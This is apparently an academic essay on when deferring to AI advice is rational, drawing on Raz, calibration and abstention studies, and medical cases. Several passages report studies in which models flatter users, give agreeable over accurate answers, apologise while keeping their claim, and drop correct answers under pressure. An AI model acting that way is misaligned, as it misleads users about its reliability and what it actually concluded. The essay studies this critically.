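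Raz replies to the surrender argument that a person who defers still uses her judgment in deciding whom to follow. His reply succeeds only if she can tell whether the adviser deserves deference. If the claimant has no idea whether the system forecasts lawsuits better than she does, she uses no judgment in deciding to follow it, just as someone can decide to follow a horoscope without using judgment.

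Her deference needs to be reliability-sensitive, meaning that she would defer less, or not at all, if the source became less reliable. Suppose the developer replaced the system overnight with one that is right 60 percent of the time instead of 90. If everything she can see stayed the same, she would sign just as readily, and her trust would not depend on whether the system deserved it. Evidence of reliability is therefore useful to her only to the extent that it would have looked different if the system had been worse.

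### Believing, accepting and relying on oneself

Placani doubts that people can satisfy the knowability condition, mainly because believing a claim differs from accepting it. To accept a claim is to act as if it were true because one thinks there is good enough reason to do so. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes someone who believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't act on that belief until he has checked, because so much depends on being right. People can also accept a claim without believing it, as when scientists work with a theory they don't think is true. The knowability condition requires belief as well as acceptance, but Placani argues that the normal justification thesis supports only acceptance. If a person will do better by treating an authority's directives as binding, she has a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but no evidence that it is.

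This objection is more damaging for states than for advisers. A state claims a right to rule, and giving good directives may not be enough to earn it. The claimant only has to believe that she will probably do better by following the system's forecast than her own, which is a factual claim that evidence can support. Placani adds that a false belief about an authority can explain why someone obeyed it but can't justify obeying it, and this does apply to the claimant. If the developer had misled her about the system's record, she would have an excuse for relying on it but not a justification.

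Placani also doubts that people can make the comparisons Raz asks for. They have to judge that deciding well matters more than deciding for oneself, but Raz conceded that these two values are sometimes incommensurable. In those cases, it is undetermined whether a person is subject to the authority. They also have to judge whether the authority improves their conformity to what Raz calls "right reason", a notion he never fully explained. It is clear what would make the claimant's forecast correct, since a court would award either more than $40,000 or less, although no court will decide if she signs. To judge the whole recommendation, she would also need to know how much a public hearing is worth to her, and there Placani's complaint about vagueness seems right.

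Raz did not apply the condition consistently. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, points to essays in which Raz says that a government with true beliefs about the good life can have authority over citizens who reject those beliefs. Some of these citizens would still reject them however long they thought about it, so they can't form the reliable belief in the government's legitimacy that the condition requires. Kirby concludes that Raz must either accept that the government has no authority over citizens who sincerely think it is wrong, or drop the condition and, with it, the claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgment.

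Raz sometimes suggested as a compromise that people need only be able "in principle" to see that an authority is justified. Kirby replies by supposing that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory was true and that John Rawls studied it at length without coming to believe it. Rawls could have believed it only if he had started from different beliefs, and Kirby says that in that sense his dog could have believed it too, if it had been a libertarian philosopher. AI developers could offer a similar compromise by publishing technical evaluations that anyone can in principle read. But if the claimant can't understand them by Friday, it doesn't help her that a statistician could, unless she has reason to trust a particular statistician.

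Whether to keep the condition is an easier choice for AI advice than it was for Raz. He had a reason to drop it, because governments have to deal with people who will never accept them. Nobody has a comparable reason to say that an AI system is an authority for users who can't tell whether it is any good. Such a user may still do better by following it, just as a traveller who picks a guide at random may happen to get a good one. But keeping the condition limits the defence of deference to users who have adequate evidence about the system.

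### Suspicious errors

Quigley (2023) argues in *Against Deference to Authority* that nobody can work out in advance which subjects to defer on. If that is right, a user can't meet the condition by identifying beforehand the subjects a system is good at and deferring on those. Quigley points out that many errors fall between Raz's clear mistakes and those that nobody could find without redoing the authority's reasoning, and that these errors are suspicious enough that a sensible person would stop and think.

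His example is the advice on face masks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020. The agency recommended masks for medical staff, infected or not, but told the public that masks were useful only for people who had the virus or strongly suspected they did. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, saw that this made little sense and that concern about supplies would explain it better. The CDC remained a good source on other topics, including vaccines. Her doubts were about this one piece of advice, and she could form them only after the agency had given it.

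The claimant would be in a similar position if the system told her on Monday that she had two years to sue and on Wednesday that she had three. She could see that something was wrong, but not which answer to believe or how far to distrust the system's other advice. Quigley thinks she should then consider everything she can find out about both the question and the source. To allow for her own bias, she can require, say, 75 percent confidence that the system is wrong before overruling it. Raz rejected discounting one's own judgment in this way, but he assumed that the person has no further relevant information, and the inconsistency gives the claimant some.

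Quigley concludes that people should replace exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience that warning signs can interrupt. For someone who consults an AI system several times a day, this is probably more realistic than deciding afresh each time whether to defer. But people form habits from the errors they notice, and a user who consults a system mostly about things she can't check will notice few errors.

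### Experience and published tests

People usually learn how far to trust a machine by using it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov et al., 2026) gives the example of a coffee machine that brews on schedule only half the time, whose owner soon stops counting on it. The owner can learn this because he finds out every morning whether the machine brewed. The claimant has no such feedback about legal forecasts. She may have checked twenty of the system's answers on other subjects and found them all correct. But a system that is wrong 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of getting all twenty right. Her sample is also biased, because the questions she could check were probably easier than the one about her lawsuit.

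Lack and colleagues use the term "fallacy of composition" for a related mistake, inferring from a system's success at one task that it is competent at others. For example, a program that detects pneumonia on chest scans may do much worse on rarer diseases or a different group of patients. A human radiologist's skill at one of these tasks is fair evidence of skill at the others, since people acquire the abilities together, but the same inference about an AI system needs separate support.

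Published tests compare many of a system's answers with the truth, which a single user can't do. They also let people trust a system without understanding how it works. Lack and colleagues cite the philosopher Alex London, who observes that physicians prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good clinical trials have shown that they are effective. Similarly, the claimant wouldn't need to understand the system if someone had tested its forecasts on a few thousand wage disputes that courts later decided. But the test would have to be well designed and use cases like hers. Lack and colleagues also cite a systematic review of studies claiming that AI outperformed clinicians, which found that only a tiny fraction had a design that could support the claim.

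Asking each question only once can also hide inconsistency. Suppose a system takes a 100-question test five times and misses three questions each time, never the same one twice. It scores 97% on every attempt, but it has missed 15 questions that it answered correctly on the other four attempts. Asking again in a new conversation and in different words would expose many of these errors, and users don't need expertise to notice that two answers conflict, but repetition doesn't expose an error that the system makes every time.

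### Agreement and stated confidence

The claimant could ask two different systems instead of asking the same one twice. Suppose each is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82 questions and are right on 81 of those, or 99 percent, so their agreement is very good evidence. But if they share eight of their ten errors, they agree on 96 questions and are right on 88 of those, or 92 percent, which is hardly better than asking one system. When two systems are equally accurate, their agreement is weaker evidence the more often they agree.

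Different developers train their models on much of the same text, so shared errors are likely, and the claimant can't tell how many there are. Two systems will also share any mistake that comes from her own account of the dispute. She learns more when the systems disagree than when they agree. If one advises her to accept and the other to refuse, at least one has probably misjudged her case, and she has good reason to pay for an hour with a lawyer.

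She could also go by how confident the system sounds. Stated confidence is useful if the system is well calibrated, meaning that things it rates 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. She can't tell from one lawsuit whether the system is calibrated, because she might win or lose after a good forecast of 70 percent. Calibration also isn't enough. If 60 percent of people with wage claims lose at trial, a system that gave every one of them a 60 percent chance of losing would be perfectly calibrated without using anything in their documents.

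In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research that gives users little reason to rely on a confident tone. Sun and colleagues found that more capable models express more confidence, though that confidence can still be poorly calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues found that models are overconfident in their first answers and then overreact when contradicted. A confident tone may therefore reflect how the model usually talks more than how reliable the answer is.

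### Answers that a user can check

For some answers, the reliability of the source doesn't matter. Suppose an AI system writes a proof for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks proofs. A small part of the program, called the kernel, verifies that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the AI system is wrong about most other things. A mathematician who has run the check isn't deferring to the AI system, although she depends on the kernel, which many people have examined and used.

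The mathematician still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the kernel checks only whether the proof establishes that statement, not whether the statement matches what she meant. If the system has written assumptions that contradict each other, it can prove anything from them, and the kernel will accept the result. Checking is still worthwhile because reading one statement and its definitions is usually much easier than following a long proof, so she has to judge only a small part of the work herself.

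The claimant can check parts of her answer in a similar way. She can add up her unpaid hours, look up the filing deadline, and confirm that the cases the system cites exist and that it describes them accurately. She then knows these things for herself, but she can't check the forecast this way. The system might describe every case accurately and still misjudge how a court would treat hers, so correct citations are only weak evidence that the forecast is right. An invented case would be stronger evidence that the forecast is unreliable, because it would show that the system doesn't check its sources.

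Being able to check an answer doesn't protect people who never check it. Fewer than 1 percent of people who see an AI summary in Google's search results click through to the source, according to a study that Lack and colleagues cite. Some of the rest probably don't care much whether the summary is right. But a user who trusts an answer because it has links, without opening them, is relying on something that an unreliable system could also provide.

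### Flattery and disagreement

A system that flatters its user gives answers that depend partly on what she seems to want to hear. Alnasser and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that assistants trained on human ratings often give agreeable answers over accurate ones, partly because the ratings are biased. If the claimant writes that $40,000 feels insulting, the system may rate her case as stronger. She can test for this by presenting the same documents in a new conversation as if she worked for the employer. If the claimant's estimated chance of winning drops from 60 percent to 30, the forecast depends on who is asking. If it stays the same, she has ruled out one kind of bias, though the system may still be wrong about both parties.

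Many users test an answer more simply, by objecting to it. To study what happens when they do, Alnasser and colleagues wrote 210 questions in seven fields, including law, health and finance, and had 14 models answer them. They challenged each answer with prepared objections, from "That's completely false" to "You're not qualified to advise on this", and collected 32,340 replies. Another model classified the replies, and a human expert checked a sample of 320.

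The models kept their original claim in 65 percent of replies, softened it in 18 percent, dropped it in 15 percent, and replaced it with a different one in 1.5 percent. Their tone did not reliably show which they had done. They validated the user, for example by praising or agreeing with her, in 85 percent of replies. They explicitly apologised in 33 percent, and in 59 percent of those replies they still kept the original claim. A claimant who reads "You're right, I apologise" may think that the system has corrected itself when it has kept its original claim. The figures for finer distinctions are less certain than those for whether a model kept or dropped its claim, because the two human annotators often disagreed about how much a reply had changed.

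Whether a model stood firm also depended on things unrelated to the truth. On advice questions, models kept their recommendation about 9 points more often than average when the objection attacked their evidence, and about 7 points less often when it denied that they were entitled to advise. Neither kind of objection contained new facts. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 percent of replies and DeepSeek 7B in 40 percent, and the differences between models did not follow their general capability. A user would have to know how a model usually responds to pressure before she could learn anything from its response to her.

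When challenged, the models also referred people to an outside source or expert in 49 percent of replies on legal advice and 57 percent on health advice, but in about 14 percent on political advice. Alnasser and colleagues think this pattern depends more on whether a recognised profession exists than on how much is at stake. If the system tells the claimant to consult a lawyer, that may be excellent advice, but it is little evidence that this particular forecast is unreliable.

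These results don't show whether models change their answers more readily when they are wrong, which is what a user would most like to know. The researchers checked the first answers only for factual questions, and about 96 percent of those were correct, so dropping the original claim was nearly always a mistake. In an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and their average accuracy fell by 17 percent. The newest models may reverse their answers less often, but that helps a user only if they still correct the wrong ones.

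Objecting to an answer to see whether the system keeps it can be a weak test, even when the system drops wrong answers more readily than right ones. Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 questions, and when the user objects, it drops 18 of its 90 right answers and 5 of its 10 wrong ones. The answers it keeps are right 94 percent of the time, so it is mildly reassuring when the system keeps an answer. But 18 of the 23 answers it drops were also right. If the user took every dropped answer to be an error, she would be mistaken more than three quarters of the time. She would do better to object only when she has a specific reason, and then to check whether the system's reply addresses it.

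### Declining to answer

A system could also show its limits by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose it would get 90 of 100 questions right and declines ten of them. If it would have gotten six of those ten wrong, it is right on 86 of the remaining 90, or 96 percent. If it picks the ten at random, it is still right on 90 percent of the questions it answers, on average. The two systems look alike to the user because each declines one question in ten.

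Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system. In their main experiment, 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw any advice the AI gave, and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they were right. One group received advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and then saw "No advice available" on two of the first six tasks. Everyone received advice on the last two tasks, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

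Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, 38 percent of the recommendations led to a switch if the AI had always given advice, compared with 53 percent if it had sometimes declined. Among the other 340, the figure fell from 73 percent to 68, which could be due to chance, although the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The confident participants also found the tasks less mentally taxing when the AI sometimes declined. Wolczynski and colleagues think this relief kept them from tiring of the advice, but they estimate that it explains only about 2 percentage points of the increase in switching.

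The researchers chose the silent tasks at random, and the advice was correct whenever the AI gave it, so the silences carried no information about its reliability. The experiment therefore did not test whether people can recognise a reliable adviser. This makes the result more troubling for the defence of deference, because confident participants became more willing to follow an AI that was no better than the other group's. Their confidence in its recommendations hardly changed, and their opinion of their own skill, rather than their actual accuracy, predicted their response. The comparison is imperfect because, on the two corresponding tasks, the AI departed from its usual advice and recommended a second good option whatever the comparison group had chosen. This may have annoyed people who had already chosen well, but the number of such disagreements did not predict how often people accepted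 advice later.

If a system tended to decline the questions it would have answered wrongly, a user would receive fewer wrong answers, even if she never noticed the pattern. To know that she was benefiting, she would need to see how the system would have done on the questions it declined. Someone else would have to test that and publish the results.

### Visible reasoning

Many AI systems write a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer, and show users the steps or a summary of them. The steps often make the answer more accurate, but Lack and colleagues argue that they also encourage people to defer for bad reasons. The steps read like a person thinking, so the system seems capable of judgment. That alone wouldn't make people defer, since they don't ask just anyone to calculate a drug dose or interpret a contract. But many people also believe that machines are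 objective and know more than people do, so a system that seems to reason also seems to reason better than its user, which makes it look like an authority.

Lack and colleagues present no experiment, so their account of how deference arises is a hypothesis, though the findings they cite from others support parts of it. Researchers have shown that the reasoning steps a model shows don't always match the process that produced its answer. In one study, some clinicians saw an explanation that contradicted established medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In other research, explanations changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice without necessarily making them better at telling right advice from wrong.

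Even an explanation that accurately describes an AI system's reasoning may describe a mistake, so Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking AI systems for their reasons. This goes too far for someone in the claimant's position. If the system says that she will probably lose because courts in her state rarely accept undocumented overtime, she can look up that claim or take it to a lawyer, which she couldn't do with a bare forecast of 70 percent. The claim is useful to her whether or not it describes how the system arrived at its forecast.

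She can also test whether a stated reason made any difference. If the system's explanation is that its forecast depends heavily on her manager's letter, she can leave the letter out and ask again in several new conversations. If the forecast stays about the same, the letter had little effect on it, which she couldn't have learned from the explanation alone. If the forecast changes, the system may still be giving the letter the wrong weight.

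### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers can try to make a system's behaviour a better guide to its reliability. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance is now organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Honesty means that a model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also “strengthen” human agency by helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

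Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful when people most need it, while one that privately decides what someone really wants substitutes its judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. A system following this passage would tell the claimant that accepting the offer means giving up a public hearing, ask how much that matters to her, and let her decide. It would also keep its forecast the same even if she made clear which one she hoped for.

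The honesty guidance could make her deference more sensitive to reliability, but only if the model is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, and she relies on it less when it says it is unsure. A sincere but badly calibrated model can truthfully tell her that it is confident and still be wrong. The Spec also can't ensure that she will respond to the model's stated uncertainty, and participants in the abstention experiment changed how much they deferred even though the AI's reliability had not changed.

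OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give a model little guidance for hard cases. The claimant can't tell from one conversation whether the system is following the Spec. She also has to trust its description of its own uncertainty, unless someone has compared its answers in many earlier cases like hers with the courts' decisions.

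## How a user's position differs from a patient's

Patients can rarely check a doctor's advice, and few people think following it is foolish. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith use this comparison to defend some reliance on the model. They write that people want to be able to depend on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or an expert even when they can't easily verify the information. Such trust is appropriate if the source is reliable and the trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability". Many people's dependence on AI could be healthy under the same conditions.

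Askell and Carlsmith also say that acceptable reliance is the kind a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The woman with the $40,000 settlement offer would probably pass this test, since she doesn't want to become an employment lawyer. But she could be happy not to learn the law and still have chosen a poor source of legal advice, so passing the test doesn't make her trust sensitive to the source's reliability.

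Patients can seldom tell good cardiology from bad, so their trust tracks a doctor's reliability mainly because other people train, license, watch and sometimes punish doctors. Users of an AI system are in the same position only if somebody does similar work for the system. Some differences between a user's position and a patient's make deference less rational, because they give the user less reason to expect a correct answer. Others affect whether she can trust the adviser as well as rely on it, or whether anyone will compensate her if the advice harms her.

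### Who vouches for the adviser

A patient who has never met her surgeon knows that he went to medical school, passed examinations and holds a licence, and that he works among colleagues who could report him. She has checked none of this herself, but some of it would probably be false if he were very bad at his job. A licence doesn't distinguish adequate surgeons from excellent ones, and the doctor Larry Nassar kept his for years while abusing patients. Still, it gives her some of what Hardwig says a layperson needs, which is good reason to think that the expert has done the necessary work.

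A user has less reason than a patient to trust the advice they get. In an essay for the media company CAFE, the law professor Nita Farahany explains that US medical device regulation doesn't cover many AI tools, at least when clinicians can independently review the recommendations. But people increasingly use chatbots with no clinician present. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their health products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. So a user can't conclude that a regulator has judged a chatbot's medical advice to be good just because the chatbot is on sale.

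Giving the model a doctor's examination wouldn't put its user in the same position as a patient. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that language models can do well on medical licensing examinations without being safe at triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A good score is better evidence of competence in human candidates, who have also spent years treating patients under supervision.

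It is more useful to ask the model questions like the user's and count the dangerous answers. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* describes a blinded comparison of three models on questions that patients ask about breathing problems. The models answered many questions accurately and safely. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of clinically acceptable answers and was the most consistent when asked again. But all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was, missed warning signs and made major safety errors, particularly in acute and high-risk cases. A user who knew only a model's overall score would probably trust it too much in the cases where mistakes are most dangerous.

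Those results apply only to the versions and prompts that the researchers tested, and newer models may do better. Testing does have an advantage over licensing, which requires a board to assess physicians one at a time. Millions of users can learn about the same adviser from one good test of a model, as long as the developer hasn't changed it since. The difference between a user's position and a patient's affects whether it is rational to defer, and better testing could narrow it.

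### Who gathers the facts

A physician can listen to a patient's chest, order a scan, or notice him wince when he sits down, while an AI system mostly works from what the user types or uploads. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude often has limited context and can't always verify claims, gather more information or consult colleagues. They give this as a reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own, and users can be cautious about its advice for the same reason.

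A user may leave out a symptom because she doesn't know it is important. She may also pass on someone else's mistake. *ChatGPT Health performance* cites earlier findings that misleading framing, such as reassurance from family or friends, can lead models to recommend less urgent care. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that patients describe illness in their own ways, and that clinicians can pick up relevant details that don't fit a system's diagnostic categories.

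Suppose a system is right 95% of the time when the user's description is complete and 50% of the time when it lacks an important fact. If users leave out such a fact in 40 of 100 cases, the system will be right in 57 of the 60 complete cases and 20 of the 40 incomplete ones, or 77 in total. A physician who questions and examines the same patients and is right about 85 of them would look worse than the system on a written test but would serve the patients better. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that the test format affects how often a model appears to fail. A published failure rate may therefore be higher or lower than the one a user faces at home.

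A system can recover some of the missing facts by asking for them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. The trial compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that guided people through structured preparation for a doctor's visit. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's circumstances, while safety was similarly high in every group. People who used the agents were also more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. These measures don't include the visit itself, so they don't show that anyone received better care, but they suggest that the design of the conversation affects how much of the patient's situation it covers.

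In another study, Google's AI took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital while physicians watched every chat. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds they had set beforehand, but they had to correct or supplement up to six of the conversations. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company funded it. The result is encouraging for supervised use, but someone at home has no physician watching to make such corrections.

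An employment lawyer would also ask the claimant about things she hadn't thought to mention, telephone a former colleague and demand the employer's timesheets. The claimant can ask the system which missing facts would change its forecast most, but she has to find them herself. How much the missing information weakens her reason to defer depends on the question. If she wants to know what a clause in her contract means, she can upload the whole contract, and the system may then have almost everything a lawyer would look at. Someone asking about a lump under her arm has less reason to defer, because a physician would feel the lump and the system can't.

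### Where the AI has the advantage

Farahany describes a parent whose child has a fever and an unfamiliar rash at two in the morning. OpenAI says that people ask ChatGPT more than 230 million health questions a week, often outside clinic hours. Farahany is critical of the shift to chatbots but accepts that they might help people who live in rural areas, have no insurance or can't get an appointment for weeks.

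These people have no physician they can reach. The test in Raz's normal justification thesis is whether a person does better by following the adviser than by deciding for herself, and a system can pass it while being worse than a doctor. The claimant, who has no lawyer and a Friday deadline, is in much the same position. The parent may have a third option, since many pediatricians' offices have a nurse on call at night. A system with less medical knowledge than the nurse but more than the parent may be most useful for advice on when to call.

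AI systems also have more time. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, was in hospital with a kidney stone when a resident prescribed an antibiotic. Simo checked it with ChatGPT, which warned that the drug could reactivate a serious past infection. The resident was relieved and explained that she had only a few minutes per patient during rounds. Simo told this story when OpenAI launched its health product, so it is poor evidence of how often such warnings are correct. But it shows how a system with less medical skill than a physician could catch a mistake, because it can go through a patient's whole history when the physician is in a hurry. Simo also didn't have to defer to ChatGPT, because the resident could assess the warning.

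On some tasks, AI systems are also more accurate than physicians. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, notes that researchers frequently report this for diagnosing specific diseases and choosing treatments for them. The evidence behind such reports varies. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, cites a 2019 review that found that deep learning systems matched clinicians on certain diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles its search returned had tested both on the same data. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. If a system has outperformed physicians in a fair test on cases like the patient's, and it has the same facts as her physician, she has reason to follow it rather than him on that question, even though he is licensed.

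Her own impression of the two advisers is a worse guide. Farahany cites a study in which people often couldn't tell AI-written medical answers from doctors' answers, preferred the AI's answers, and rated even inaccurate ones as valid and trustworthy. A fluent, unhurried adviser will seem better than a rushed one whether or not its answers are correct.

### How far the authority reaches

Wolff thought it reasonable to give up some autonomy to his doctor by committing himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribed, but only where his health was concerned. He wrote, "I do not make him my legal counselor as well." On his view, a person can give up independent judgment on a single question, on one type of question, for a limited time, or on everything.

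Askell and Carlsmith ask readers to imagine a brilliant friend with the knowledge of a doctor, a lawyer, a financial adviser and any other expert they might need. The people Kant complained about relied on a book, a pastor and a physician to think for them, and one assistant can now replace all three. A user may ask it about her symptoms on Monday, her lawsuit on Tuesday and her marriage on Wednesday. Each question may be reasonable, and she never decides to hand over her judgment on everything. By the end of the year, she may still have given up more of her judgment than Wolff would have given up to any doctor.

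This breadth weakens Grundmann's defence against absurd advice, which relied on what a patient knows from other fields and about other experts' opinions. The defence works only if the patient learned those things from a source other than the expert giving the advice. Suppose the system told the claimant last month that employment lawyers exaggerate their clients' chances to win business. If a lawyer now contradicts the system and tells her to refuse the offer, she may dismiss the lawyer's advice because of what the system told her.

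A user's confidence in a chatbot can also spread from one subject to another. In 2026, a Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he says the chatbot often combined this advice with spiritual guidance. If that is true, he may have trusted the medical advice partly because he liked the spiritual guidance. A patient would be more likely to notice if his cardiologist started combining the two.

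Having one adviser for everything is useful when problems overlap. The settlement may affect the claimant's taxes, and another year of litigation may harm her health. An employment lawyer might not consider either. She can keep this benefit and still set Wolff's kind of limit by deciding beforehand which questions she will defer to the system on. Doing so protects her autonomy, and it makes her deference more rational if she also learns about those subjects from other sources.

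### Second opinions

A patient who doubts her surgeon can see another one. The second surgeon probably read the same textbooks and follows the same guidelines, so he isn't fully independent, but he has treated different patients and can examine her himself. A user who starts a new conversation with the same AI model gets a much less independent second opinion. Askell and Carlsmith note that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can compound or recur across conversations. A physician who misunderstands a guideline gives bad advice to her own patients, but a popular model with the same misunderstanding may give bad advice to everyone who asks it, and they won't discover the mistake by comparing answers.

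A physician and an AI system are more likely to make different mistakes, so they can be useful checks on each other. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss Kempt and Nagel's proposal that a physician consult a second physician only when the AI system's diagnosis differs from her own. Suppose the physician and the system are each right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82, of which 81 are correct, and disagree on 18. If a second physician, who is also right 90 percent of the time and whose errors are also independent, reviews only those 18, about 97 of the 100 diagnoses will be correct.

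The second physician helps less if she makes the same mistakes as the first. If she repeats half of them, the total falls to 94, and if she repeats all of them, it falls to 90, which is no better than the first physician alone. The rule also fails if the first physician adopts the system's answer. The physician and the system then never disagree, so nobody calls the second physician, and all ten of the system's errors reach patients. Similarly, a patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms may be reassured when her doctor agrees, without knowing that the doctor consulted the same model.

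### The patient whose physician relies on AI

A patient who sees a doctor, then, may still depend on AI. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, examine clinicians who use machine learning systems when a patient's life is at stake. They call highly digitised workplaces of this kind artificial epistemic niches. A clinician's dependence becomes harmful, in their sense, when she can't critically assess the system's output in the situation she is in, and ignoring it would be a moral risk that she couldn't justify then and there. She is therefore morally obliged to comply.

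Imagine a physician in intensive care who receives a warning that a patient will collapse within the hour unless she gives him a certain drug. He looks stable to her, but she has no time to find out what caused the warning. If she ignores it and he dies, she can't point to anything she knew that justified ignoring it. She gives the drug, as almost anyone in her place would.

Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven use "harmful" to describe the effect on medical professionals, who are supposed to exercise judgment but can't in these situations. The term doesn't imply that patients do worse, and the physician's compliance may well save lives. She has less freedom than the claimant, who can turn down the system's advice and bear the consequences herself. The problem may grow over time if physicians who rely on such systems lose skill. Pozzi and colleagues think suitable workplace design can address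 the problem. A hospital might, for example, show physicians which measurements triggered a warning, or reserve urgent warnings for conditions in which it has tested them thoroughly.

The patient in this example believes his physician has judged the drug to be right for him, but she is passing on an answer she couldn't assess. His belief that he needs the drug can still be rational if the hospital has good evidence about the system, but her training and licence no longer do much to support it. He keeps his legal protection, because she still has a duty of care and a licence to lose. He can hold her responsible for the decision even though she didn't understand the reasons for it.

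Other physicians have more freedom to use their own judgment. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma imagine a 75-year-old with sudden shortness of breath, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and a small clot in the lung. An AI system that has performed about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. Untreated clots in the lung can kill, but blood thinners can cause dangerous bleeding, and clinical guidelines don't settle how to treat a clot this small. The patient is stable and has told Dr Parker about bad experiences with these drugs.

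Dr Parker has grounds for her opinion and can explain them to the patient, so she isn't harmfully dependent on the system. The case also shows why Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma reject any general policy of deferring to the system, overruling it or asking another physician. The doctor and the system may both be partly right, since the system compares this patient with many similar ones while Dr Parker knows what he told her. Another physician's opinion wouldn't remove the uncertainty about which risk is worse for him.

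Patients may never learn that their physician used an AI system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a test of a language model at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, where researchers asked patients for written consent before the consultation. Ordinary clinics may not ask. In experiments covered by *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, people trusted a physician less and were less inclined to seek care when told that the physician used AI to make a diagnosis. These studies mostly recorded what people said they would do, so the effect on real patients may be smaller.

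### Relying on a system without trusting it

Hatherley argues that patients lose something when AI systems take over a physician's authority, even if the systems are more accurate, because an AI system can be reliable but not trustworthy. He illustrates the difference with two men. Stan is a burglar who has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday. His plan relies on her doing so again, but he doesn't trust her. Brendan has a chronic illness. When his pain gets worse, he both relies on and trusts Dr Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years.

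Philosophers distinguish trust from mere reliance in several ways. Hatherley, for example, is confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he doesn't trust it to. Russell Hardin thought that when we trust people, we believe they take our interests into account because they are ours. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust involves counting on someone's goodwill. Others hold that when we rely on people, we predict what they will do, and when we trust them, we also think they ought to do it. Hatherley argues that AI systems can't be trusted on any of these accounts, because they have no motives and therefore no goodwill, and because it would be misguided to blame one for a fatal misdiagnosis.

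Losing trust could affect patients' health as well as their feelings. Hatherley cites research suggesting that patients who trust their physicians are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and follow their treatment. A person who relies on an AI system without trusting it might hide her drinking from it, though she might also find it easier to admit to a machine.

Mainz replies that patients mostly care whether a medical system is accurate and consistent. He accepts that a program can't be trustworthy if trust requires motives, but thinks this doesn't matter, and compares the complaint to criticising a beloved vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He adds that Mark Coeckelbergh's account of trust allows for trustworthy machines, because it requires only that people believe a machine will do what it is supposed to do. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics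 in radiology and oncology, reports a position between these two from Alvarado, who thinks that if any trust in AI is appropriate, it is trust in the system as a provider of information, which doesn't involve care or benevolence.

Mainz is right about the rationality of deferring when a user has good evidence that covers her case. A patient with reliable figures for thousands of similar patients gains little accuracy from knowing that her adviser cares about her. Goodwill is more useful when she lacks such evidence. Brendan can expect Dr Smith to telephone him if a safety warning about his medicine comes out next month. Nobody has measured how often she does this, but he bases his expectation on her concern for him. The user of an AI system would need some other reason to expect the system to alert her.

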